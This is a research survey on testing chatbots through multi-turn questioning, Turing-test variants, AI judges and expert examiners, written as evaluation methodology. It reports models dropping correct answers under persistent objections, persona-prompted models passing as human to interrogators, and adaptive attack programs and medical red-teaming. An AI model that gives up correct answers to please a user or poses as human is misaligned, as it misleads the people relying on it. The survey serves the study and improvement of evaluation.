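In one set of 140 conversations, 88 failed within the eight rounds, on average at round 5.7. If the conversations that had not yet failed had faced the same risk in every round, that many failures would have come at round 3.9 on average. The risk therefore seems to have grown as the objections accumulated, unless the more effective objections tended to come late.

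The researchers also measured how far each user message moved in meaning from the one before. Abrupt jumps were associated with a much higher hazard, while a large total distance over the conversation was associated with longer survival. The researchers suggest that models adapt to gradual change, but longer conversations also have more turns in which to accumulate distance, so part of this apparent protection may be a result of survival rather than a cause of it.

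*Reasoning models* write out long working before they reply, which might be expected to help them defend their answers. In a second study, *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged the correct answers of nine such models with eight kinds of message in random order. On a score that penalises early failures most, all the models except Claude 4.5 were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning.

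The models differed widely. GPT-5.1 kept its correct answer through all eight rounds in 545 of 578 conversations (94 per cent), and Claude 4.5 did so in 317 of 664 (48 per cent). Claude's accuracy averaged over the rounds was still 86 per cent, so the average does not show how often a persistent user could get a wrong answer. Few of these changes were permanent. Most often, a model that changed its answer stayed wrong for at least two rounds and then returned to the right one. The result can therefore depend on when the questioning stops.

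The researchers sorted the failures into five types:

| Type | What happened | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | The user asked "Are you sure?" or simply disagreed | 338 |
| Social conformity | The user claimed expertise, said most people disagreed, or pretended to agree on a wrong answer | 337 |
| Emotional susceptibility | The user felt misled or was rude | 278 |
| Reasoning fatigue | The model switched back and forth | 239 |
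| Suggestion hijacking | The user proposed a particular wrong answer | 155 |

Self-doubt and social conformity make up half of the total, but they cover five of the eight kinds of message, so their share doesn't show that they are special weaknesses. If every message worked equally well, they would account for 62 per cent of the failures that the researchers tied to a message, and they account for 61. Proposing a particular wrong answer has the lowest count because only one kind of message did it. Per message, it was the most or second most effective tactic against every model.

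The researchers identified "reasoning fatigue" from answers that switched back and forth, and for all nine models the number of fatigue cases equals the number of conversations with that pattern. Despite the name, these cases are therefore not separate evidence that the models' reasoning got worse in later rounds.

Both studies used prewritten messages that did not depend on the model's previous reply. Neither study included a neutral request to answer again, so some of the changes may be due to ordinary randomness rather than pressure.

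### When length adds little

Other results show failures that come early and do not accumulate under continued questioning. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found this pattern in a pilot of only 15 conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 by the second follow-up, then stayed at about 60. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so even the early drop isn't clearly an effect of the conversation.

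A long conversation history does not necessarily do a strong model much harm. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants can use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 kept 94 per cent of its correct answers when the history became very long. The open models tested lost far more.

Length can also affect the judge. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of discussions, one from Reddit and one written by a language model, and asked which was real. The 203 participants included in the analysis were right 61 per cent of the time. The researchers had predicted that longer discussions would be easier to judge, but they found no significant overall effect of length. Accuracy peaked at eight comments and fell to about chance at sixteen. Only accuracy at eight comments differed significantly from accuracy at one, so the later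 decline is uncertain.

The readers may have grown tired, and the researchers also suggest that longer discussions contain enough natural variety to hide their origin. These participants could only read, whereas an interrogator can use extra time to ask about whatever seems suspicious. Fatigue could still matter in a long interrogation, such as the eight hours of interviews each judge must conduct under the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor wager.

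Models have passed short Turing tests, but GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, failed one without a time limit. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), each interrogator questioned a person and the model for as long as they liked. Although the interrogators were not experts on AI, 36 out of 37 identified the machine.

The extra time may not explain the result, because the test also differed in other ways from those in San Diego, where models passed for human even in 15-minute conversations. GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that did best there. Its instructions were also to write formally, in no more than two sentences, and to ask few questions, while an earlier San Diego prompt had described a young person who used slang and didn't take the game seriously. Temtsin and colleagues didn't limit any of their interrogators to five minutes, so we can't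 tell from their experiment how many would have spotted the machine in that time.

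## Questions that depend on earlier answers

Li, Krishnan and Padman wrote their objections in advance, so a model that defended its answer well got the same next message as one that defended it badly. In *adaptive questioning*, the interrogator chooses each question based on the answers so far. Even a conversation of two questions is adaptive if the second depends on the answer to the first. If changing the witness's answers wouldn't change any later question, the questioning isn't adaptive, however long it is.

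Some tests fall in between. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, the simulated user adapted each message to the conversation but couldn't ask about anything odd in a reply.

### What a follow-up can find

Suppose an interrogator asks a witness for a prime number above 100 and the reason it is prime. The witness offers 113 and explains that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it. This is correct, so an interrogator with a fixed list of questions would award the point and move on. This interrogator instead asks why the witness stopped at 7. A good answer would be that 11 × 11 is 121, so 113 can't be a product of two primes larger than 7. The witness says instead that 7 is the largest prime with one digit. That is true but irrelevant, so the interrogator asks whether 143 is prime. The witness tries the same four numbers and says yes, but 143 is 11 × 13.

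The witness's rule gives the right answer for every number from 8 to 120, so a fixed list could include dozens of numbers in that range without exposing the mistake. The list's author might have included 143 by luck, but could hardly have included "Why did you stop at 7?", because that question would make no sense to a witness that had chosen 127 and also tried 11.

Follow-ups also save questions. Suppose a witness is weak in one of 20 subjects, and establishing the weakness takes five hard questions on that subject. A fixed list needs 100 questions to test every subject this thoroughly. If one easy question on the weak subject draws a suspiciously vague answer, an adaptive interrogator needs at most 20 easy questions and five hard ones. With a budget of 50 questions, the fixed list covers half the subjects and has an even chance of missing the weakness.

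An adaptive interrogator can always choose to follow a fixed script. With the same number of questions, a chatbot's worst-case performance under adaptive questioning therefore can't be better than under fixed questions, and it may be much worse. *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented by Jain, Hartmann and Li at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reported that an attacking program that learned from earlier replies succeeded far more often over 15 rounds than on its first attempt. The target kept no memory between rounds, so the gain came from the attacker's adaptation and extra attempts, not from pressure building up in the target.

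### Live interrogators and transcript readers

In a *displaced* Turing test, people read the transcript of someone else's interrogation and judge whether the witness was human. If they do worse than the original interrogator, the difference might show how much it helps to choose one's own questions. In an *inverted* test, a machine is the judge.

An early comparison suggested that choosing the questions helps an interrogator a great deal. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, used 500 transcripts of conversations with one witness each. The live interrogators had been right 64.8 per cent of the time, while people who read the transcripts were right 48.6 per cent of the time, which is about chance. As readers, GPT-4 was right 36.4 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4 per cent. But the interrogators and the human readers came from different populations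 and took part at different times, so the 16-point gap between them might have had little to do with the questions.

Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), repeated the experiment with a single population. In the live part, 111 students played 616 games of up to five minutes, again with one witness at a time. Another 50 people each read a random 50 of the transcripts, and GPT-4o judged the whole sample that these readers had covered between them. This time the human readers did almost as well as the interrogators:

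| Judge | All witnesses | Human witnesses | AI witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 64% right | 71% | 60% |
| Human readers | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4o as reader | 49% | 92% | 25% |

The 4-point difference between the two human groups wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove it was zero. A rough calculation from the reported statistics gives a range from about 5 points in the readers' favour to 13 in the interrogators' favour. Choosing one's own questions could therefore still help, though probably not by as much as the 16 points in the earlier study.

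Even the 4-point gap may not come entirely from the choice of questions. An interrogator can see how long each reply takes, which a transcript doesn't show, and people may pay closer attention to a conversation they are taking part in. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the gap may be small because the interrogators didn't know which questions would be most revealing, or because the models were good enough to answer convincingly whatever they were asked.

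This comparison also doesn't isolate adaptivity, because the readers saw questions that the original interrogator had been free to adapt to the witness's answers. The readers couldn't pursue their own suspicions, but they benefited from the interrogator's. A better experiment would let half the interrogators ask whatever they liked and have the other half put the same questions, in the same order, to a new witness. Both halves would question a witness live, but only the first half could choose questions in response to the witness's answers.

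### A perfect score with other explanations

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, October 2026) shows a much larger gap. It covers 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges, but most of its six tasks, such as captioning pictures and naming the main colour in an image, do not involve conversation.

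For the conversation task, people and nine AI models chatted about set topics such as films and sports, usually for up to 24 messages. The manuscript *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* reports that judges who read these conversations recognised human speakers 66 per cent of the time and AI speakers 47 per cent, an average of 57 per cent. In a separate live test, each judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 through a phone app, and the judges identified the machine every time.

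It is tempting to credit follow-up questions with the jump from 57 to 100 per cent. But the app limited each conversation to 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges, and the judges were also right in the conversations with a single exchange, which left no room for a follow-up. Something else must have been enough to give GPT-3.5 away. Zhang and colleagues point to several other differences:

- *Purpose*: nobody in the recorded chats was trying to unmask anybody, while the live judges could ask about family or advanced chemistry.
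- *Comparison*: the live judges had a human and a machine answering the same questions.
- *Refusals*: GPT-3.5 sometimes answered an unsafe or personal question by saying that it was an AI.
- *Typing*: the human witnesses typed on phones, so the length and timing of their replies differed from the model's, despite the researchers' attempts to match them.

The researchers then replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama-3-70B, a model released in 2024, and disabled its safeguards. In 188 conversations of up to eight exchanges, 28 judges no longer had a perfect score. They did better with more exchanges. This fits the idea that follow-ups help, but it would also happen if the judges only benefited from asking more questions.

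### Noticing what an answer reveals

An interrogator has to get revealing answers from the witness and recognise that they are revealing. *Inverse Turing Bench* suggests that ordinary interrogators often fail to recognise them. It consists of 557 pairs of transcripts from the live tests in San Diego, each with one human witness and one AI, and the judge has to say which is which. The original interrogators were right on 54.6 per cent of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, which did not choose the questions, was right on 77.9 per cent, and GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was right on 75.9 per cent. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI text, reached 89.4 per cent when given only the witness's side.

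The conversations therefore already contained much of the evidence a skilled judge needed, and more freedom to ask questions wouldn't have helped an interrogator who overlooked the answers.

Opus was right 96 per cent of the time when the AI witness had no persona, but only 59 per cent of the time when the prompt described an introverted student at home in internet culture. The live interrogators' accuracy fell from 69 to 40 per cent, so they took the machine with the persona for the human more often than not. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, because it measures how predictable the wording is, not how believable the character is. But it identified ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, only 59 per cent of the time, while Opus and GPT-5.5 did so every time. GPTZero detects wording that resembles a language model's output, and ELIZA's doesn't.

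The comparison favours the readers in one respect, because the best of them came out after the models they were judging and may have seen text by those models during training. The interrogators in the original experiment had no such preparation. GPT-4, an older model, scored 48 per cent on the same pairs. It is also unclear whether the readers would do as well on everyday conversations, since the questioners in these transcripts were trying to expose a machine.

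Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a statistical classifier, a much simpler judge, to label single sentences from their conversations as human or AI. It recognised 65 per cent of the human sentences and 67 per cent of the AI ones. It did slightly worse than the human judges when the sentences came from a model that wasn't in its training data. A detector can therefore look impressive because it relies on patterns specific to the models it was trained on.

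### Language models as interrogators

A language model can also ask the questions. Software gives it a goal, such as finding out whether its partner is human, passes messages between the two, and prompts it for a verdict at the end. Each question can depend on every earlier answer because the model's input contains the whole exchange, but the model may instead go through unrelated topics as if reading from a list.

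In October 2026, Agarwal reported in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that seven chatbots had identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. The result comes from *When machines judge humanness*, in which seven models, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked a hidden partner up to ten questions in each test. The 238 tests included 1,714 questions, about seven per test.

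*KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (2026), a German news report, counts the three successes out of all 238 tests, which makes the models look even worse than they were. That total includes tests with human partners, where there was no AI to find. According to the report, 20 members of the research group served as the humans, and the AI partners had either minimal or detailed instructions. If each of the seven models questioned all 20 people, that would account for 140 tests, and the other 98 would come from each model questioning seven AI partners under both sets of instructions. All three successes came with minimal instructions, a rate of 6.1 per cent. The models identified none of the partners with detailed instructions, which asked for a consistent personality, short replies and occasional small mistakes.

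A judge that always said "human" would have been right in 140 of the 238 tests, or 59 per cent, without identifying any machines. The seven models came close to doing this, and they also rated the AI partners as more likely to be human than the real people, with average probabilities of 88 and 78 per cent. GPT-4o was also biased towards "human" when it read transcripts, calling 81 per cent of all witnesses human. A judge who has to pick the human out of a pair can't call both human, which is one reason not to compare the score of 3 in 98 directly with the results on *Inverse Turing Bench*.

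The questions may explain part of the failure, because freedom to choose the next question is of little use to an interrogator that looks for the wrong signs. The models asked most often about feelings, memories and behaviour, and they usually justified their verdicts by citing an authentic personality or believable emotions, which a persona prompt supplies. *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* reports that on the rare occasions when a model did recognise an AI, the main clue was the uniform structure of the AI's answers.

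### When extra turns help

Newer models have done better at a different task. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, replaced the human in Turing's game with another machine. Model B questions a hidden partner, which is either a second copy of B or model A pretending to be B, with equal probability. If p(A, B) is the probability that B's verdict is right, then B's advantage over guessing is

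d(A, B) = p(A, B) − 1/2.

A passes against B if this advantage is no more than a small number ε chosen beforehand. If ε = 0, A passes only if B does no better than chance.

The researchers ran 2,160 such games among nine models. For five selected pairs, they also fixed the number of turns, from one to eight. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude's success rate was 40 per cent with one turn and 90 per cent with three or more. When Claude imitated Gemini, Gemini's success rate rose from 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. But Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, hardly ever caught Gemini, however many turns it had.

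So extra turns help an interrogator that can use them. But this doesn't show that the gain came from adapting questions to earlier answers, because three turns allow three questions, and even unrelated questions might have raised the success rate. The experiment needs a version in which the interrogator writes all its questions before seeing any answers. If its success rate stayed near 40 per cent, adaptation would probably explain the rise in the original version.

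General ability isn't a reliable guide to skill as an interrogator either. GPT-5.4 was the best impostor of the nine, fooling the others in 91 per cent of its games, but as an interrogator it was right only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Gemini fooled its interrogators less often, in 73 per cent of games, but was right 81 per cent of the time as an interrogator. Organisers should therefore test a model as an interrogator before using it as one, rather than choose the model with the highest benchmark scores.

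### Comparing systems that faced different questions

Adaptive questioning makes systems harder to compare. If system A makes a mistake about dates in its second answer, a good interrogator will ask it several more questions about dates. System B may get the same question right, and the interrogator will move on to other subjects. If A then fails five questions and B fails three, the difference may come from the systems or from the questions. Neither number estimates how often the system fails in ordinary use, since the interrogator deliberately asked more questions where a failure seemed likely.

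If testers save the questions that worked against A and ask B the same ones, A will look worse even if the two systems are equally weak overall, because the questions came from a search for A's weaknesses and no one has searched for B's. Testers can reduce this bias by also asking A the questions that worked against B. But many follow-up questions won't make sense after a different answer, as when a tester asks "Why did you stop at 7?" of a system that didn't stop there.

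It is usually better to keep the interrogator's method the same and let the questions differ. For example, the organisers might set 20 goals, such as getting the witness to call 143 or some other composite number prime, and let the interrogator choose the wording, with ten turns for each goal. The score is the share of goals that the interrogator reaches. Every system then faces the same goals and the same limit on turns, even though the conversations differ. A list of goals covers only the failures that the organisers thought of, so a thorough test also needs time for interrogators to search freely for others.

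The same people should question every system. Suppose an experienced interrogator finds a failure in 60 per cent of conversations with A and 50 per cent with B, while a beginner finds one in 30 per cent with A and 20 per cent with B. Both find A weaker. But if the beginner questions only A and the expert questions only B, the failure rates will be 30 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, and A will seem much more robust. If each questions both systems equally often, the rates are 45 and 35 per cent, and A correctly ranks as the weaker system. Half the interrogators should start with A and half with B, because people learn from their first few conversations and get tired later.

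Such comparisons need many conversations. Testers need about 370 independent conversations with each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 45 and 35 per cent at the usual level of significance. Mitropolsky and colleagues based each of their pairwise results on 50 to 80 games, so the margin of error is roughly 11 to 14 percentage points when the true rate is near one half. That many games can distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but not two models ranked next to each other.

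Their summary scores also depend on which opponents are in the pool, because each score is an average over the other eight models. Adding several weak interrogators would make every impostor look better. The individual results don't always form a single order either, since A can pass against B, and B against C, while A fails against C. At the strictest threshold, when A passed against B and B passed against C, A also passed against C just under 60 per cent of the time.

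Another version of the test had one model question all the others. A model can repeat the same instructions with every system and doesn't tire, but its strength as an interrogator has to suit the systems under test. As interrogators, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 32B couldn't rank the others when the threshold was above zero, while Claude Opus 4.6 could still tell some of them apart at a threshold of ε = 0.3. An interrogator that caught every impostor couldn't rank them either, because they would all fail.

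The interrogator may also change between tests, even if its instructions stay the same, because most of these models run on their developers' servers and an update can alter the questions they generate. Testers who want to compare this year's system with last year's should therefore test last year's system again, using the same version of the interrogator for both.

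## What expert questioners add

An interrogator can only follow up on an answer that seems odd, and what seems odd depends on what the interrogator knows. An informed judge knows about AI systems, while a *subject expert*, such as a physician or a mathematician, knows the topic under discussion. Many people have only one of these kinds of knowledge, and each kind leads to different questions.

Someone who knows about language models might ask how a farmer and a goat can cross a river in a boat that holds them both. They can cross together in one trip, so most people would never think to ask. But the question resembles an old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and some models have answered with several unnecessary crossings, probably because the puzzle was so common in their training data.

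Experts can write tests that depend on specialist knowledge. In an example from *The PIEE Cycle*, a framework for stress-testing language models in medicine, a plastic surgeon describes a patient who has been forgetting her diabetes medicine and has an HbA1c of 9. The surgeon says her diabetes seems to be under control and asks whether to go ahead with an operation on her nose. The premise is false, because HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over about three months and doctors often aim for about 7. The questioner had to know what the number meant to write this test. The model left the decision to the surgeon but strongly encouraged putting the patient's safety first.

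Some wrong answers also take subject knowledge to recognise. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT recommended INR monitoring for patients on direct oral anticoagulants. INR is a clotting test for older blood thinners such as warfarin, and it isn't suitable for monitoring these newer drugs. A doctor who relied on it could miss a risk of bleeding or clots. Because the advice sounds careful and uses real terms, an expert on language models would have no particular reason to doubt it.

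### The argument for expert judges

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. Chatbots word their errors as fluently as their correct answers, so lay people miss many of them.
2. Subject experts notice these errors.
3. Lay verdicts therefore overstate how good a chatbot is.

Much of the evidence that lay people miss errors in fluent answers comes from studies of older models. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients. They classed 44 per cent of the model's answers as low-accuracy, based on ratings by four physicians. In their experiments, 300 members of the public found low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow potentially harmful advice.

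The "low accuracy" label was broad, though. An answer received it if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of these answers may have contained no clear error. Some of the doctors' answers were curt and full of typing mistakes, which made them easy to match. Participants rated the high-accuracy answers above the doctors' answers, so they may have noticed some of the difference in quality.

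*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study of newer chatbots, found similar results. Ten lay people and five physicians rated the chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The lay ratings were favourable for every model and differed little between models.

Lay people may find it even harder to notice what an answer leaves out. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, turned 65 court cases into scripted three-turn conversations and ran them on 23 models. Four attorneys then read ten transcripts each, including some from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They found false statements, but they also faulted the chatbots for not asking certain questions. One attorney noted that chatbots didn't ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries, although clients tend to "just focus on broken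 bones". When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several models suggested legal options such as bankruptcy. A foreclosure attorney would first have found out whether the owner could afford to keep the house or would do better to sell it.

These transcripts could pass a sentence-by-sentence fact-check and still be poor advice. But no lay people read them, so the audit doesn't show how many of the omissions an ordinary client would have missed. The attorneys also read the original court case before each set of transcripts, which may have made them more alert to danger.

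### How well experts notice errors

The claim that experts notice errors is true only in part. Krichevsky and colleagues had three physicians compare answers from ChatGPT with answers from a hospital's drug information centre. Each physician read both answers to 70 real questions and marked those with factual errors:

| Physician's experience | ChatGPT answers marked wrong | Hospital answers marked wrong |
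|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 (46%) | 4 (6%) |
| 4 years | 23 (33%) | 5 (7%) |
| 23 years | 39 (56%) | 12 (17%) |

The most experienced physician marked the most errors, but the least experienced came second. With only one physician at each level, the effect of experience can't be separated from that of personal habits. The senior physician also marked errors in three times as many hospital answers as the junior one, so part of the difference may be strictness. All three recognised ChatGPT's answers almost every time, which may have influenced their marks. The model was GPT-3.5, from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but the disagreement between the physicians is still useful evidence.

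Whole professions can miss an error. A 1985 paper on asset bubbles by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole contained a false result for more than 40 years, during which other researchers cited it over 2,000 times, as Toda (2026) recounts in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*

Lay people who miss errors that experts catch won't necessarily rate a chatbot too generously, because they may also mark down good answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand. Lay raters who prefer simple answers could therefore underrate a chatbot that gives thorough ones.

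Experts aren't always harsh either. In *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025), 17 physicians gave a diagnostic chatbot average ratings between 4.06 and 4.41 out of 5 on every item, though they were somewhat more hesitant about its coherence over several turns. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*, clinicians tested a new medical version of ChatGPT in 6,924 conversations before its release in April 2026, and physicians rated 99.6 per cent of the responses safe and accurate. Even expert physicians mostly measure average-case performance when they ask the questions that come up in their work.

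### Subject experts in live conversation

OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional* includes ordinary and adversarial questions from physicians. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a physician's review of the benchmark, 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed to it. Some used the medical version of ChatGPT for routine work, while others tried to make it fail. OpenAI selected 525 conversations from 15,079 candidates, and about a third of those selected came from the adversarial attempts. At least three physicians worked on the scoring rules for each conversation. Other physicians then wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI.

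The chatbot scored 59.0 overall and the physicians 43.7, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. On typical conversations from routine work, the scores were 69.0 and 55.7, but on difficult ones they did not differ significantly. The overall score doesn't show how often an expert can make the system fail, because OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. GPT-5.4 powered the chatbot and also did the grading.

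In an earlier study, *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals worked in teams to stress-test older versions of ChatGPT. They wrote 376 prompts, and medically trained reviewers who re-examined the answers found 20.1 per cent of them inappropriate. Later models gave inappropriate answers to about a fifth of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately, so an expert's approval of one version doesn't carry over to the next. Because the teams were mixed, the results don't separate the clinicians' contribution from that of the technical professionals.

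Toda's experiment shows in more detail how an expert's questions work. In May and June 2026 he asked several models about economics papers whose mistakes he had helped to find or correct. He first asked whether the key result was correct, then challenged the model's reply. Here are the opening replies for three of the papers:

| Paper | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
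| Tirole (1985) | Endorsed the proof | Endorsed the proof | Found gaps, but called the core logic correct |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | Endorsed the proof | Called it essentially correct | Found the error |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | Accepted the main claim | Rejected it | Rejected it |

Tirole's proof assumes that once a certain quantity shrinks to zero, the interest rate must settle at its long-run level. Toda said he didn't understand why. Gemini offered a justification, and when Toda explained why that failed, it offered another. It conceded only when he uploaded his own published correction. Claude conceded after a few challenges, but its proposed counterexample violated an assumption of Tirole's result. ChatGPT Pro conceded after one pointed question and, after several more prompts, produced a valid counterexample with a complete proof.

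A concession alone would be weak evidence, since models also give up correct answers when a user keeps objecting. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that in simulated consultations a clinician's reasoning could push a model toward either kind of recommendation. An expert who already believes there is an error may therefore talk the model into agreeing. ChatGPT's counterexample is better evidence because its validity doesn't depend on what Toda believed. He had turned off the model's memory and web search, and the counterexample differed from his own, so the model probably didn't copy it.

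Toda was a single questioner who knew where to look, and he concluded that no model would have found the flaw in Tirole's paper without such guidance. Neither his experiment nor the two medical ones had a lay comparison group. They show that experts can expose serious failures, but not how many more they expose than a layperson would with the same system and time.

### Cost and disagreement

Experts are scarce and expensive. Escher and colleagues offered each attorney $100 to review ten short conversations, and estimated that labelling all 26,910 of their chatbot responses by hand would take almost 31 weeks of full-time work. Software can do some of the labelling, and the researchers had a language model label which responses contained legal advice after checking its labels against their own on 102 examples.

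They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two human labellers scored 0.78 with each other, while the model scored 0.62 with one and 0.59 with the other. The model's labels were good enough to show broad trends, but less dependable on any single answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) likewise found that that year's models fell short of human experts at labelling specialist material.

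Another approach is to let an AI search for errors and have experts check what it finds. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed all 29 AI-written proofs that an AI judge had flagged as wrong. They overturned three verdicts because the judge had treated a missing special case as an error when the proofs were correct. This approach saves time, but the experts see few of the errors that the AI misses. They also checked a random 18 of 371 proofs in a category that the judge had not marked as wrong. Even if all 18 were sound, up to about 15 per cent of the 371 could still be faulty.

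Experts also disagree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met set criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Chance could account for much of their agreement in the other 77.5 per cent. The physicians passed 77 per cent of answers overall, and two people who passed that many at random would agree about 65 per cent of the time (0.77² + 0.23²), so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36. Raters in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* also agreed on 78 per cent of items when they graded harm, but their κ was 0.72 because they would have agreed on only about 23 per cent by chance.

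Differences between individual physicians explained just 2.4 per cent of the variation in their judgments, so replacing a few unusually harsh or lenient ones would hardly reduce disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Test designers can therefore remove some disagreement by describing each case more fully, although Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of it.

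Using several experts per case also helps. If three experts are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. But experts with the same training may share blind spots, as the persistence of Tirole's error suggests. A report should therefore give the split between experts as well as the majority verdict.

### Questions users wouldn't ask, and answers experts don't know

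Physicians' questions may not represent what patients need. A physician describing a car accident would probably mention numbness or confusion without being asked, so the conversation might not show that the chatbot fails to ask about them. An expert can find such failures by playing a patient or client who mentions only what seems important to a lay person. Experts can also review conversations that lay people have already held.

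Conversely, an examiner who marks every unfamiliar answer as wrong will underrate a strong system. In *IMProofBench* (2025), research mathematicians who graded AI-written proofs were surprised by correct solutions that used methods they didn't know. Toda considered ChatGPT's repair of the Kocherlakota proof more elegant than the correction he had co-written.

One remedy is to ask questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Kocherlakota's flawed proof relied on the assumption that a sequence that never settles down must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. When Toda challenged this, Gemini suggested the counterexample sin(√t). It swings between −1 and 1 forever, but more and more slowly, so its steps shrink towards zero. A reader who knows some trigonometry can confirm this without trusting Gemini or Toda.

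Formal proofs go further, because a computer checks every step. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that mathematicians normally judge a paper's reliability partly by signs such as the quality of its exposition, and that these signs don't help when one AI system produces papers in bulk. Mathematicians don't need such signs when a proof is formally verified, but no program can verify whether a homeowner should fight a foreclosure or sell the house.

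An examiner who doesn't know the answer can still ask for its parts. In *The Mathematician Leads*, Hofer (2026) describes working with a frontier model on a mathematics project that crossed several fields. He found the model's broad knowledge useful, but it also made the model drift off course. Whenever the model proposed a link between two areas, he required it to name the objects it was comparing, explain how to translate one into the other, list what the translation preserved and what it assumed, and identify where the link was most likely to fail. Hofer could then examine each part separately, even when the link itself was new to him.

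### Specialists in AI as judges

Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines, which would exclude the judges that the Metaculus rules require. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing expected experts to be biased against the machine. In 1948 Turing wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. That is a good reason to keep specialists out of a test of whether people regard a machine as intelligent, but it matters less when the aim is to expose a machine, because a judge who can predict its behaviour knows which questions to ask.

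Researchers have mostly followed Turing in not using experts as interrogators. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), which reports the untimed test that GPT-4-Turbo failed, excluded interrogators from computer science and philosophy. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by the San Diego researchers, leaves recruiting experts in AI or psychology to future work.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue for longer conversations and for using both subject experts and people experienced in detecting language models as evaluators. Their own experiment used neither group. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and tested Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. In the simple version, each worker chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always an AI. In the enhanced version, each worker passed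 a short quiz about the rules, then chatted for five minutes with an AI and a person side by side. Both people received a bonus if the worker identified the AI.

| Model's instructions | Simple test | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 28 of 41 right (68%) | 27 of 29 right (93%) |
| Persona | 18 of 41 right (44%) | 22 of 31 right (71%) |

The enhanced test changed the time, the format, the pay and the instructions at once, so the results don't show how much the extra three minutes helped. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because a worker who always answered "AI" would have been right every time in the simple test, whereas a worker guessing in the enhanced test would be right 50 per cent of the time on average.

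The closest thing to a test of expertise was a question about the workers' experience with AI. In the simple test with a persona, workers who described themselves as advanced did worse than those who described themselves as intermediate. Only 41 people took that test, and nobody checked their self-descriptions.

No one appears to have measured how much better AI specialists are than ordinary people at exposing a current chatbot. Aaronson's quick success against Eugene Goostman is an anecdote about a much weaker program. In larger tests, people who reported knowing more about language models were not consistently more accurate.

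A proper comparison would give specialists and lay people the same models, human witnesses, time and pay. If lay judges were right 65 per cent of the time and specialists 80 per cent, about 140 independent games in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The organisers would also have to verify the specialists' expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, online workers who claimed expertise in English scored 68.5 per cent and those who didn't scored 69.0 per cent. Student language experts recruited locally scored 80.8 per cent.

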